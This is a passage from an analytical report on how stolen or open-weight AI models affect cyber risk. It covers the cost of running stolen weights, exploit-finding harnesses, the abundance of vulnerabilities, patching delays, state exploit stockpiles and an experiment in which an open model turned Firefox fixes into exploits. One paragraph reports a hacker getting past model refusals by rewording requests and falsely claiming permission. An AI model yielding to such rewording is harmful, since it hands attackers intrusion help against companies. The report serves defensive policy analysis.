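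Tom's Hardware says a suitable set of eight H200s would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. It quotes a rental price of $3.79 an hour per card, which comes to about $22,000 a month for eight running continuously. A successful ransomware gang could afford that rent, and it would be a small expense for a state.

Tom's Hardware is more doubtful about what ordinary hackers could do with a copied model. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented H200s would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. But that assumes the cards produce only 100 tokens a second in total, as if they were running one task at a time. According to vLLM, four of AMD's data-centre processors can hold about 114 tasks of 128,000 tokens each in memory at once with the Flash model. Running many tasks at once slows each one but usually produces far more text per dollar.

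A thief could also rent the hardware only for as long as each job takes. If eight rented H200s ran the Flash model about as fast as Z.ai's servers, the eight-hour exploit session would cost about $240 instead of $20.40. That is about twelve times the price, but it won't stop many criminals.

Renting leaves records with the cloud company, so a thief may prefer to work offline. *GLM-5.3-Flash FP8 running on 2×L40S (sm_89) + EPYC 9845*, a user's notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes running the Flash model fully offline on a single server with two cheaper cards. The cards can hold less than a third of the weights, but the model uses only about 18 billion of its parameters for each token, so much of the rest can sit in the server's slower ordinary memory. A larger stolen model would need a bigger machine, and reading from ordinary memory is slower, but a patient attacker with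 a few targets might accept that.

### The harness can matter as much as the model

Someone who steals only the weights has to find or build a harness. Riegler and colleagues tested how much a harness can contribute by pairing one with a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) and using the pair to look for nine flaws they had planted in a program of about 550 lines.

The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop. It combined several copies of the model with conventional tools, including hand-written test inputs designed to crash the program and a search for suspicious code patterns. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts and let the model work alone, it couldn't produce any crashes and pointed to the right line of code for only two flaws. The conventional tools had accounted for nearly all of the full system's results, and another part of the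 system had also found the one flaw credited to the model.

The researchers had improved their harness over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, so they don't treat the perfect score as evidence of how it would do on other software. They also didn't try larger models, so the experiment can't show whether a strong stolen model would need as much help. Anthropic's GLM-5.3 sessions suggest it would need less.

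A study by Liu and colleagues, which Riegler and colleagues cite, is closer to a thief's situation. Liu and colleagues compared publicly ranked harnesses around the same model on 89 command-line tasks, and success rates ranged from 20% to 80%. They also built a system that improves its own harness automatically. Using an open-weight model, the system found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.

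That search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate in Anthropic's estimate for modifying GLM-5.3, it would cost about $65,000. A well-funded thief could pay that to get better results from a stolen model without changing its weights.

Harnesses are software, so people can copy them too. Riegler and colleagues accept that building theirs took months of work and specialist knowledge, which supports the view that a model alone won't help most attackers. But they argue that published harnesses spread quickly and that states and organised criminals can build their own. Anthropic found in June 2025 that models without special cyber training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines when given a suitable toolkit. Models have improved a lot since then.

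### How much skill the thief needs

In much of the GLM-5.3 evidence, people spent very little time, but they were security researchers. They can do more in twenty minutes than a beginner because they know which flaws to combine. The stronger evidence about what beginners can do is Anthropic's report that its engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. They still had a carefully prepared test setup and colleagues who could help if it broke.

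Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) investigated attackers' use of AI for a year and, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared the cases with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They argue that the cases challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are. A low-skilled operator with a capable model may therefore do more harm than a defender would expect. However, the cases come from a company's monitoring, which wouldn't detect a thief running a stolen model privately.

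Criminals could also buy the skill and hardware they lack. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts an underground market in harnesses and in access to open models that sellers run on their own computers, similar to existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. The prediction is plausible because sellers already trade accounts for commercial models. A spy agency that stole a closed model would have little reason to sell access to it. Other thieves would have to choose between profit and secrecy, because the developer would probably learn of the theft sooner if they had more customers.

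An attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so it has to be reliable. Anthropic reports that in one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only by luck. A model can therefore make failed attempts less likely, but the attacker still has to deliver the exploit to the victim and avoid detection afterwards.

### Does a stolen model age?

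A copied model doesn't lose its abilities when newer models overtake it. GLM-5.2 can still do what it could when Z.ai released it in June 2026, even though CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 had overtaken it. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, but it was well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 from the day Z.ai announced it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores on the same benchmark as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

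When newer models surpass a stolen one, the thief loses some advantage over rivals, but the targets are no safer. They become safer only if defenders fix the flaws that the stolen model can find and exploit, perhaps by searching with newer models, or if software makers add protections that it can't get past. The stolen model may also work against new software, since a model can read code written after its training ended. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote eight Windows exploit chains for flaws published after its training data ended.

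The earlier calculation can include ageing. Suppose the number of new exploits a month starts at g and falls steadily, reaching 37% of its original level after S months. If S differs from T, the average usable life of an exploit, the number still usable after t months is

g·S·T/(S−T) · (e^(−t/S) − e^(−t/T))

The table again uses invented inputs: 20 leaked exploits, four new ones a month at the start and a usable life of six months. For the ageing model, S is twelve months.

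| Months since the loss | Leaked arsenal | Model that never ages | Model that ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 11.2 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| 36 | under 0.1 | 23.9 | 2.3 |

The ageing model's stock peaks at 12 after about eight months and then declines. Over its whole life the model gives the thief g·S exploits, or 48, but only gradually. It does more total harm than the 20 leaked exploits if S is longer than five months. Nobody has published a measurement of S, and it probably varies a lot by target. A browser maker that searches its code with the newest models might make an old model useless against its browser fairly quickly, while that model could keep finding flaws for years in hospital equipment that nobody updates.

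A thief can also keep a stolen model useful for longer. Better harnesses can improve its performance with the same weights, and a state with enough expertise could train it further, as Z.ai did when it more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score without changing the base model. Somebody has to repair an exploit when the target software changes, but a stolen model may be able to do some of that work itself.

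## Does an abundance of AI-found flaws make a single leak matter less?

A software maker that keeps searching its code with the newest models can gradually fix the flaws that an older, stolen model could find. Some people go further and argue that this searching makes any single leak much less important. They say AI models find huge numbers of flaws, and people who search separately tend to find the same ones. They conclude that somebody will soon find and fix the flaw behind any secret exploit, so a state that loses the exploit loses something that was about to stop working anyway.

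This argument combines two claims that are in tension, that flaws are plentiful and that searchers keep finding the same ones. If flaws are very plentiful, two searchers will mostly find different ones, and a secret exploit will last. If searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may not be many to find. Both claims can hold only if each search covers most of the flaws that matter, or if some flaws are so easy to find that everyone finds them.

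### The dispute before AI

Security researchers debated this question long before AI models could search for flaws. In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security specialist Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy the world's vulnerabilities, paying ten times any rival bid, and publish them all. He accepted that the plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse. Fixing one flaw removes 2% of what an attacker could find in a program with 50 flaws, but almost nothing in a program with 50,000.

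In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. He also thought that when one person finds a flaw, someone else has often just found it or is about to. His example was Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that went unnoticed for two years until two teams found it within days of each other.

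In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked for evidence that software runs out of flaws. They followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. About 62% of the vulnerabilities reported had been in the code from the start of that period, and reports of those old flaws became less frequent over time. The old code seemed to be getting safer, but slowly, since the median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to be found.

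Reports can also fall because searchers have found everything their methods can find. In 2026, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw must have been there for nearly all the years that Ozment and Schechter studied. Many of the other flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old.

Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris measured rediscovery directly in *Taking Stock* (2017). Using records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, they estimated that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. RAND's estimate from the same year was under 6%. A plausible reason for the gap is that RAND compared a private stockpile with public discoveries, while Herr and colleagues used bug reports for popular software such as browsers and Android. Many people hunt for bugs in those products, and if one of them can find a flaw, others probably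 can too.

Before AI, a typical secret exploit had between a one in twenty and a one in five chance of being rediscovered each year. A leak made a big difference because it turned that chance into a certainty.

### What OpenAI found in Linux

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model, later launched as GPT-6 Cyber, against the newest version of the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group listed 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours. A third tried to trigger each one and succeeded with 1,724. The last group wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine.

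Several of those exploits used the same flaw, and news reports describe the remaining total of 948 in different ways. The Vanguard USA cites one outlet that called them "potential issues" and another that said the owners had already patched everything. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* states that the system "found, validated, and generated patches for 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities". Linux's maintainers had not necessarily accepted those patches.

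The run cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this type. OpenAI's figure leaves out the cost of training the model and having staff review the results, but even several times $1,280 would be far below either prize.

An early run of the system produced unintended evidence that these flaws are dense. The agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 of them reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. If an agent can accidentally find a second zero-day a tenth of the time, fixing one flaw can't be much of an obstacle.

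Hardening the kernel left fewer flaws within reach, but exploits remained cheap. OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a contest that uses a kernel with extra protections. The system wrote 21 root exploits for $32,936. That is about $1,570 each, only about a fifth more than on the ordinary kernel.

### How much the searches overlap

OpenAI's run also gives a rough idea of how often searchers find the same flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so somebody already knew about the other 360, or 38%. By OpenAI's own count, ten days after the run began, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299, which also adds up to 360.

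The 38% counts everything that people had made public by a certain date, so it isn't a yearly rate like RAND's. OpenAI may have prompted some of the public discussion by sending in reports. The figure also misses flaws that a spy agency or criminal gang had found and kept quiet. Still, it suggests that several well-equipped searchers working on the same program in the same months find many of the same flaws, as two groups working separately did with PHP2Shell.

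Suppose, then, that each thorough AI search finds 38% of the flaws in a program and that the maker fixes them all. A state's secret exploit has a 62% chance of surviving one search. If every flaw is equally easy to find, its chance of surviving k searches is

0.62^k

and hardly any secrets would be left after five. But Schneier was probably right that flaws differ. Suppose half of them are easy, with a 70% chance that a search finds them, and half are hard, with a 6% chance. The average is still 38%, but the secrets last much longer.

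| Searches, with every find fixed | Secrets left if flaws are alike | Secrets left if half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 38% | 49% |
| 3 | 24% | 43% |
| 5 | 9% | 37% |

The first search or two would eliminate much of a stockpile of flaws in either case. Repeating the same search would then find few of the flaws that are hard to find, and a careful agency might deliberately keep those.

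Firefox is the best real example of repeated searching for flaws. After Mozilla fixed flaws found by Mythos Preview and other models, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber on the browser and found 81 more unreported flaws that Mozilla rated high severity (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026)). Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said they turned up even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the code.

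Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the earlier searches, and the reports don't give their ages. Every earlier search had missed the others, so a secret exploit that relied on them would have kept working. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the new model also found 30 known Firefox issues to be more serious than people had thought.

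Better models make hard flaws easy to exploit. On the same Linux test system, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, and the newer model exploited 948. An agency whose exploits had survived the searches of spring 2026 might have lost many of them by November. A few months is far shorter than the 6.9 years that RAND found exploits last on average.

AI searches would probably take longer to find some kinds of flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave without crashing or doing anything else that automated tools can detect. For example, those tools may not flag a login page that lets in the wrong user. Anthropic found that simple prompts worked better than elaborate ones for finding such bugs, so AI searches may find them too.

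The claim that someone will find the flaw behind a secret exploit within a few years looks fairly strong for popular open-source software. OpenAI expects frontier models to be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a project contains "within the next few years". There is much less evidence about programs that few people search for flaws.

### Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it

The abundance argument also assumes that whoever finds the flaw gets it fixed. Searches shorten an exploit's life only if the people who find flaws report them. A criminal who finds the same flaw as the NSA has no reason to report it, so the flaw stays open and becomes more dangerous.

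Even when the finder reports flaws willingly, fixing them takes time. OpenAI's agents needed 12 hours to list the possible Linux bugs, but after ten days 545 of the 948 flaws had no patch on the way and no public discussion. OpenAI's researchers check all exploits and patches before sending them to the maintainers, who then have to review them again. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI had passed on 304 critical findings by early November.

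Linux kernel maintainers may be catching up. TechSpot (2026) reports that each new version now fixes nearly 2,000 registered vulnerabilities, compared with about 500 for several years before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true". If this continues, the backlog will shrink. A shrinking backlog wouldn't show that the kernel was running out of flaws, since a stronger model could produce another few thousand reports in a day.

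According to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026 and that the number under attack was rising similarly. If attackers already had more exploits than they could use, extra flaws should have barely changed the number they attacked. The increase suggests that they still have some use for more, although the figures may partly reflect better detection.

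### One exploit compared with a system that makes them

The most direct measure of an exploit's value is the cost of replacing it. By that measure, AI has made some individual exploits almost worthless. If a competent attacker can get a new Linux root exploit for $1,280, a leak of one from a government arsenal saves that attacker about $1,280 and some time. OpenAI's researchers advise treating any ordinary account on an out-of-date machine as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. In that case, a leaked root exploit gives such an attacker very little.

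All 948 Linux exploits, however, require the attacker to be running code on the machine already. EternalBlue did not, so WannaCry could use it to spread by itself from one computer to another. Remote exploits like that are much harder to replace. Mythos Preview never managed one for the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models did produce remote exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, but one flaw is far fewer than hundreds. An abundance of local exploits therefore doesn't make leaking an exploit like EternalBlue any less dangerous.

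The cost of an exploit also depends on who wants it. A gang with no AI system and no exploit writers can't make a replacement for $1,280, but it can use a leaked exploit for free once someone puts it online. An abundance of flaws will only partly protect the public from a leak until most criminals can make their own exploits, and by then that ability would be a bigger worry than the leak.

Abundance makes the leak of a system that makes exploits matter more. In the earlier formula, a program with many flaws raises g, and so raises the thief's eventual stock of exploits, g·T. OpenAI's newer model exploited 5.7 times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a thief's output rose by the same factor, defenders would have to cut the usable life of each exploit by a factor of 5.7, for example from six months to about one month, to keep the thief's stock the same.

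Each exploit in that stock may be worth very little, but a thief who can replace it overnight doesn't mind losing it. Abundance therefore can't show that losing a system matters little. That would take a separate argument that many other people already have equally good systems, or soon will, so that g₀ catches up with g in the formula. The relevant evidence for that claim is the measured lag of four to seven months, not the number of flaws in Linux.

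### Searching first with the stolen model

A developer whose model has leaked still has its own copy. It could run that copy on important software and report the results to the makers, who could then fix many of the flaws that the thief would have found. This would give the makers only an approximate list, whereas the owner of a leaked arsenal can tell them which flaws it used.

The same invented figures give an idea of how well this might work. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search with the stolen model finds 38 on average. The owner searches some number of times, the program's maker fixes every flaw those searches find, and then the thief searches once.

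| Owner's searches | Thief finds, if flaws are alike | Thief finds, if half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the earlier table, flaws that are hard to find kept a secret exploit usable, but here they help the owner of the stolen model. The thief has the same model, so it tends to miss the same flaws for both of them. When flaws are hard to find, one search by the owner removes about two-thirds of what the thief would have found. The owner does better to search for flaws with the model than to try to track down stolen copies.

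The need for computing power probably favours the owner too. The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that if frontier models are very expensive to run, a terrorist group that stole one could make little use of it, and that a country with more chips could do more with a model than a rival that had the same one.

But the thief has to search only the software its target uses, while the owner has to search everything that anyone might attack. If a thorough search cost $100,000 per program, searching a thousand programs would cost $100 million, about what Anthropic offered its partners in credits. A government could pay that. Much important software is closed-source or exists only inside one company, though, and the owner would need permission to examine it, which a thief who had stolen the source code would not.

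Better tools could also break the symmetry in the table. A thief with more training tasks or a better harness would find flaws that the owner's searches had missed. The owner would also have to know about the theft and repeat its searches as programmers wrote new code.

Publishing so many patches at once could even help the thief, since attackers can use patches to write exploits. If the owner found a thousand flaws and organisations took months to install the fixes, the thief could get hundreds of usable leads without searching for any.

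Developers can avoid some of these problems by searching for flaws before anyone steals the model. OpenAI aims to get its models to defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale" through Daybreak, its programme for approved security teams (OpenAI). It limits GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and, according to International Business Times, backs a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money. Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos Preview for a similar purpose. Access limits can also slow defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, security researchers have complained that the limits in one tier of Daybreak leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models without safeguards.

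Z.ai gave defenders two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's release. Axios reported that the company let chosen security partners use the model and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. By then Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Two weeks is enough time to search a lot of code but not to fix the flaws found, judging by the 61 Linux patches in place ten days into OpenAI's project.

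### The release of GLM-5.3

Nobody has leaked Mythos Preview's weights, but the release of GLM-5.3 nearly shows what a leak would have done. In Anthropic's own tests, the two models were similar at writing exploits, and from September 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3.

More than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter that little had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He accepted that a leak would have been bad and led to more attacks, but he thought it would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in risk. He also said that people who warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction, that these models would cripple important computer systems, and he expected it to prove wrong.

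Lambert had in mind warnings from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert found the writer Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable, although Mowshowitz predicted chaos, with attackers holding zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software.

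A run of serious vulnerability announcements followed in October, including PHP2Shell and flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab, and some people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to his claim at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He said he largely stood by it but was nervous, and that he wasn't a cyber expert. He expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software, and now doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to the people who had warned, in measured terms, of a period of instability.

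He did not accept that the events of October had proved him wrong. Incident response teams were under strain, but he thought that might be a sign that the system was working. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products. He gave little weight to the newly reported suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because crypto companies have always suffered big hacks.

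The evidence counts against the most alarming version of the prediction. Millions of people could have downloaded a model that writes browser exploits, and public infrastructure kept working. To explain why, Lambert cites an exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The exploit could read files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to set up a malicious page, get people to visit it and make money from whatever the exploit collected.

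However, GLM-5.3 is an imperfect stand-in for a leak in April. Software makers had spent several months fixing flaws with Mythos Preview and similar models before GLM-5.3 was released, but in April they had barely begun. If criminals had had Mythos then, they would have been searching code that no comparable model had examined, and they could have used nearly all the exploits in the first rows of the tables above. The restrictions that Lambert thinks made little difference may be part of the reason the result in September was mild.

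Defenders also knew about GLM-5.3 and could run it themselves, whereas a spy agency with a stolen model would keep quiet. If the agency used its exploits carefully against a few targets, the public evidence might look exactly as it does now. A month or two is also not long for criminals to learn a new tool. Nobody has published a good count of attacks that used GLM-5.3, so it is unclear how much of the October trouble, if any, came from it.

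Uren already believed that restriction can't work, partly because a hacker with modest skills and poor operational security had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks the same person could now do equally well with an open-weight model on his own computer, and that governments should focus on tightening security.

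That argument is persuasive for ordinary hacking but less so for well-defended targets, where the open models tested since he wrote have lagged most. Even if every restriction eventually fails, one that lasts six months gives software makers that much longer to search their code with a model attackers don't have.

### What happens to state hoards

If companies keep finding and fixing flaws at this rate, governments will lose many of the zero-days they have been saving. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion piece, predicts that intelligence agencies will lose sources of information and rush to build replacements with their own AI. It also claims, without evidence, that a number of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that states had built up over decades. The age of a flaw doesn't show that anybody was using it, but the prediction doesn't depend on this claim.

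The labor needed to maintain a stockpile shows why an agency might switch to generating exploits with AI. At RAND's rate, a stockpile of 100 zero-days loses about six a year, and one person working at BUSBY's pace would need a little over four months to replace them. If AI searches raised the losses to a third of the stockpile each year, replacing them would take one person about two years, not counting the search for new flaws. An exploit-generating system could make the replacements with a small fraction of that labor, at least for exploits as easy to make as the Linux ones.

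An agency with an AI system that can find software flaws has less reason to hoard them. It can search a target's software when it needs access and use a flaw before anyone else finds it. It would also lose less by reporting flaws, because it could expect to find others, and it would have more reason to report them, because a rival with a similar model might find the same ones. A government that follows this reasoning would have fewer secret exploits to lose in a leak like the Shadow Brokers one.

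A government that can find exploits with AI is unlikely to give up its stockpile entirely. Finding an exploit on demand may take days that a military operation doesn't have, and an untested exploit may crash the target and reveal the attack. The flaws most worth keeping would be those that AI searches miss, such as subtle logic bugs or flaws in equipment whose code few outsiders can read. Leaks of these flaws would do the most damage, because nobody else would have been close to finding and fixing them.

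Smaller organisations would benefit less from the fixes. The Cipher Brief predicts that county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts will go without patches for years. An agency or a thief could keep using exploits against them long after large companies had fixed the flaws.

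## Does AI-accelerated patching shorten the life of leaked exploits?

If AI helps people patch faster, T, the average usable life of an exploit, should fall, and a leak should do less harm. How far T falls depends on which part of patching gets faster.

Patching takes four steps. Somebody finds the flaw, a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker releases it, and the owners of the affected machines install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster. It has also sped up writing and releasing fixes at some companies, but there is little sign so far that it has sped up installing them.

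### Finding the flaw

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. After a month, several of the roughly 50 partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, as saying it finds several a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

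Defenders don't have to find the flaws themselves when the leaked code is public. After a secret theft like Williams's, someone outside has to find the same flaws independently. Faster searching makes that more likely, but it can still take a while. By early September 2026, a suspected Chinese espionage group was exploiting an unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that the fix came more than two months later.

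### Writing the fix

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress in software security now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch flaws, because finding them had become easy. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source projects. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

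Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Progress on the open-source flaws has been slow since then. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, bringing the total to 37,966, but marked only 15 more as fixed, bringing that total to 217. In June, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

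The ledger certainly undercounts Glasswing's fixes. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed its total, and Garrity himself attributes 442 registered vulnerabilities to Anthropic. But an undercount doesn't explain why the total barely moved in two months. Maintainers also spend some of their time on reports that don't lead to important fixes. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and rated six others as low severity.

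Over the same two months, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. If that is what happened, the ledger makes patching look slower than it was, because an exploit stops working no matter who gets the flaw fixed.

### Releasing it

Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users. For the 18 fixes in Anthropic's n-day study, the median wait was 19 days, which Xiao and colleagues consider fast for the industry. Mozilla has since moved from roughly monthly to weekly updates, and Chrome also updates weekly.

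Microsoft still releases most of its fixes once a month, so a fix that is ready at a random moment waits about two weeks on average. According to Hackaday, these releases grew from an average of around 100 vulnerabilities fixed a month in 2025 to more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. The makers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have decided to release fixes more often after repeatedly seeing a second researcher find a flaw that an AI tool had already found.

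Researchers are also giving software makers less time to fix flaws. Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it before publishing the details. It is dropping the extra 30 days and will cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027. Tighter deadlines push makers to release fixes sooner, but if a maker misses one, attackers get the details of a flaw that has no fix.

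### Installing it

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is probably relatively fast. Verizon's median patching time for flaws already under attack was 43 days, and TechInformed puts the average for mid-sized businesses at 56 days.

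Most of this delay has little to do with coding skill. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that organisations test patches first because a bad one can crash their systems. That worry is reasonable. According to Hackaday, Reuters reported in November that experts and US officials blamed rushed patches for a string of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. Microsoft 365's worldwide outage that month was an exception, since the faulty update behind it had run for more than three months without trouble.

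Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. Digital Today cites an attack on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after researchers disclosed the flaw, and one on a program called Marimo 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. In August 2026, a campaign against the PaperCut print server began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

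IAPS reproduces an estimate that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The most recent average is probably too short. If the estimate groups flaws by disclosure date, a flaw disclosed in March 2026 would be included only if someone had exploited it within weeks. But the fall since 2018 is so large that this bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

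### How much a faster fix is worth

Suppose a secret exploit leaks and the software's maker learns immediately which flaw it uses. Writing the fix takes 14 days, the average for Mythos Preview's findings. Releasing it takes another 19 days, as it did for Firefox, and the typical organisation then takes 43 days to install it, according to Verizon. The exploit therefore works against that organisation for 76 days. If a slower organisation took a hypothetical 180 days to install the fix, it would stay vulnerable for 213 days.

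| What changes | Typical organisation | Slow organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 days | 213 days |
| The maker writes the fix in 1 day | 63 days | 200 days |
| The maker writes it in 1 day and releases it 1 day later | 45 days | 182 days |
| Installing takes half as long | about 55 days | 123 days |

Writing the fix fourteen times as fast shortens the exploit's life by 17% at the typical organisation and only 6% at the slow one. Even if the maker also releases the fix almost immediately, the slow organisation remains exposed for 182 days. Halving its installation time would shorten that exposure by 90 days.

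The measured figures come from different software and different organisations, so the totals are only illustrative. They may overstate the benefit of developing fixes faster, because many leaked exploits use flaws that already have a fix. The fix for EternalBlue was a month old when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. How long an exploit like that remains useful after the leak depends only on how quickly organisations install the fix.

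### Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox and Chrome

Anyone who reads the source code, including attackers, can study a fix before it ships. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of how much an attacker could do in that time. GLM-5.3 had the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release. It had to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet and build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited.

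An open model that turns patches into exploits succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements when it publishes them, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but the model could tell which ones fixed security flaws. Nobody helped it after the first instruction, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

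Weekly releases can still leave users exposed for days. If a fix becomes public just after one release and ships in the next, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit has five to six and a half days to use it before any user can get the update. With the older 19-day wait, the attacker would have had 17 to 18.5 days, so Mozilla's faster schedule has cut this period by roughly two-thirds.

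Against the most recent versions, published fixes weren't enough. The model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, and it found the same one in every attempt. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. As with Coruna's browser exploits, one fix can break several attack chains that rely on the same flaw. Because the model found this flaw every time, Mozilla might have found it earlier by running GLM-5.3 on Firefox.

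Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. The fair comparison is with the total Firefox budget, which also exceeded $100,000 including preparation and early tests, rather than with the $1,000 for each finished attack. Similar spending on both well-maintained browsers therefore produced six successful attacks on Firefox and none on Chrome.

They warn against concluding that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. In Hacktron's tests, a more capable closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, had already compromised Chrome. Still, the result suggests that good engineering can keep a capable model out long enough to matter when a thief's lead lasts only months.

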